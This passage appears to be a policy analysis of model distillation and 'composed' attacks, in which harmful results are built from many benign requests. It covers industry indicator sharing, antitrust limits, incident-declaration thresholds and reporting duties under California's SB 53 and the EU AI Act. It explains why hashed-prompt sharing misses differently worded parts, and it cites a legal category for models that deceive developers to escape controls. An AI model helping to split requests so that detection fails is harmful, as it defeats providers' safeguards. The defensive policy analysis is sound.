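Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. After the July campaign, OpenAI also shared details with the Forum because, as Johnson reports, other companies' models had the same weakness.

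Useful indicators include account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and *hashed prompts*. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets two companies check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. With an ordinary hash, changing one letter produces a completely different code, so hashes can expose a template that an attacker sends to several providers, but not five differently worded parts of one program. To detect composition, companies would have to share what each customer obtained, which would reveal far more about innocent people.

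US antitrust law has limited this cooperation. Just Security quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, who testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Some sharing is presumably legal already, but companies' lawyers can't be sure how much. Attackers can also use providers outside the Forum, which does not include SpaceXAI or any startups.

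A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that share information or help each other against listed AI risks, if they can prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose. It would also protect companies that agree to delay releasing models, if they notify the Justice Department first. Just Security's article makes a good case that legal uncertainty matters, although its authors developed an earlier version of the proposal and support the bill.

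The list of risks covers distillation directed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran if it significantly threatens national security. It also covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear and offensive cyber weapons. A hacking tool assembled across many interactions could therefore qualify, but a network of fake dating profiles probably would not.

Legal protection would not remove the competitive obstacles to sharing. Shared indicators can reveal a company's customers and detection methods to its rivals, and a company that bans a distiller may lose the revenue to a competitor that doesn't. Sharing can also spread mistakes, since an innocent customer could lose access to every provider if they all act on one company's false alarm. Companies should therefore share the evidence behind an alarm and the alarm's known error rate, and let each recipient decide what to do.

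### When to declare an incident

Some security standards define an incident as a series of events that are each unwanted or unexpected, which would exclude a campaign of benign requests. An organisation can set its own rule, and a sensible one is to declare an incident when the evidence indicates that one actor, or several working together, has obtained or is close to obtaining a combination that the organisation would have refused, even if there has been no damage and no single request was wrong in itself.

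Fernbrook could apply this rule as follows:

- For composition, one linkable group has received all the necessary parts or all but one, and separate evidence, such as a false identity or a victim's report, points to misuse.
- For extraction, coordinated accounts have collected more than 10,000 distinct answers about one skill without permission.
- For a deposit, a reviewer has shown that several changes together create a flaw, even if each change looks harmless.

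Requiring separate evidence in the first case protects developers of backup software. Fernbrook should also have an earlier "suspected campaign" stage, at which it preserves the relevant records before they expire.

The rule should also set the date of discovery, because reporting deadlines often start then. In OpenAI's July case, a rule with a threshold of 1,000 users showing the same extraction pattern would have set that date at 25 July at the latest, regardless of what the company later learned about who was responsible.

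### Whether reporting laws cover a campaign

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

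- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Distillation doesn't fit any of these well. The attacker copies answers without touching the weights, and the model doesn't escape or deceive its developer. A composed attack could fit only as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a "single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes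 without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

The law doesn't say whether to judge five ordinary answers together if they may amount to expert help only when someone combines them. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, which may be true of every part but not of the combination. The condition about oversight is a further obstacle for cyberattacks, because people generally still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data in the operations Anthropic described in September. The phrase "single incident" is less of a problem, because many requests can lead to one disaster, but it might exclude a campaign that robs thousands of victims separately.

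The EU's AI Act is broader. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, must report *serious incidents* without undue delay. These include any that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" could cover harm from a program that someone assembled from several answers.

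The code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The provider has two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and 15 for serious harm to health or property. The report should describe the chain of events and any related patterns from monitoring, including near misses, which makes it well suited to a distributed campaign. However, a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report.

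| Situation | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| A rival copies a model through ordinary accounts | No report | Probably no report, unless it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| A provider stops a composed attack before it causes harm | No report | Probably no report |
| A composed program causes a few victims serious losses | No report | Probably a report, once the provider knows its model was involved |
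| Composed weapon instructions kill more than 50 people | A report, if the combined answers count as expert help and the public-information exclusion doesn't apply | A report |

These readings are inferences from the wording, since neither law mentions campaigns of benign requests. California could remove much of the doubt by stating that several related interactions can together amount to expert-level help, even if each answer is publicly available. Both laws could also require a confidential report when a provider stops a campaign that would probably have caused reportable harm. That duty should begin only once the provider has confirmed the campaign, because reporting every suspicious pattern would send regulators mostly false alarms and a lot of information about innocent customers.
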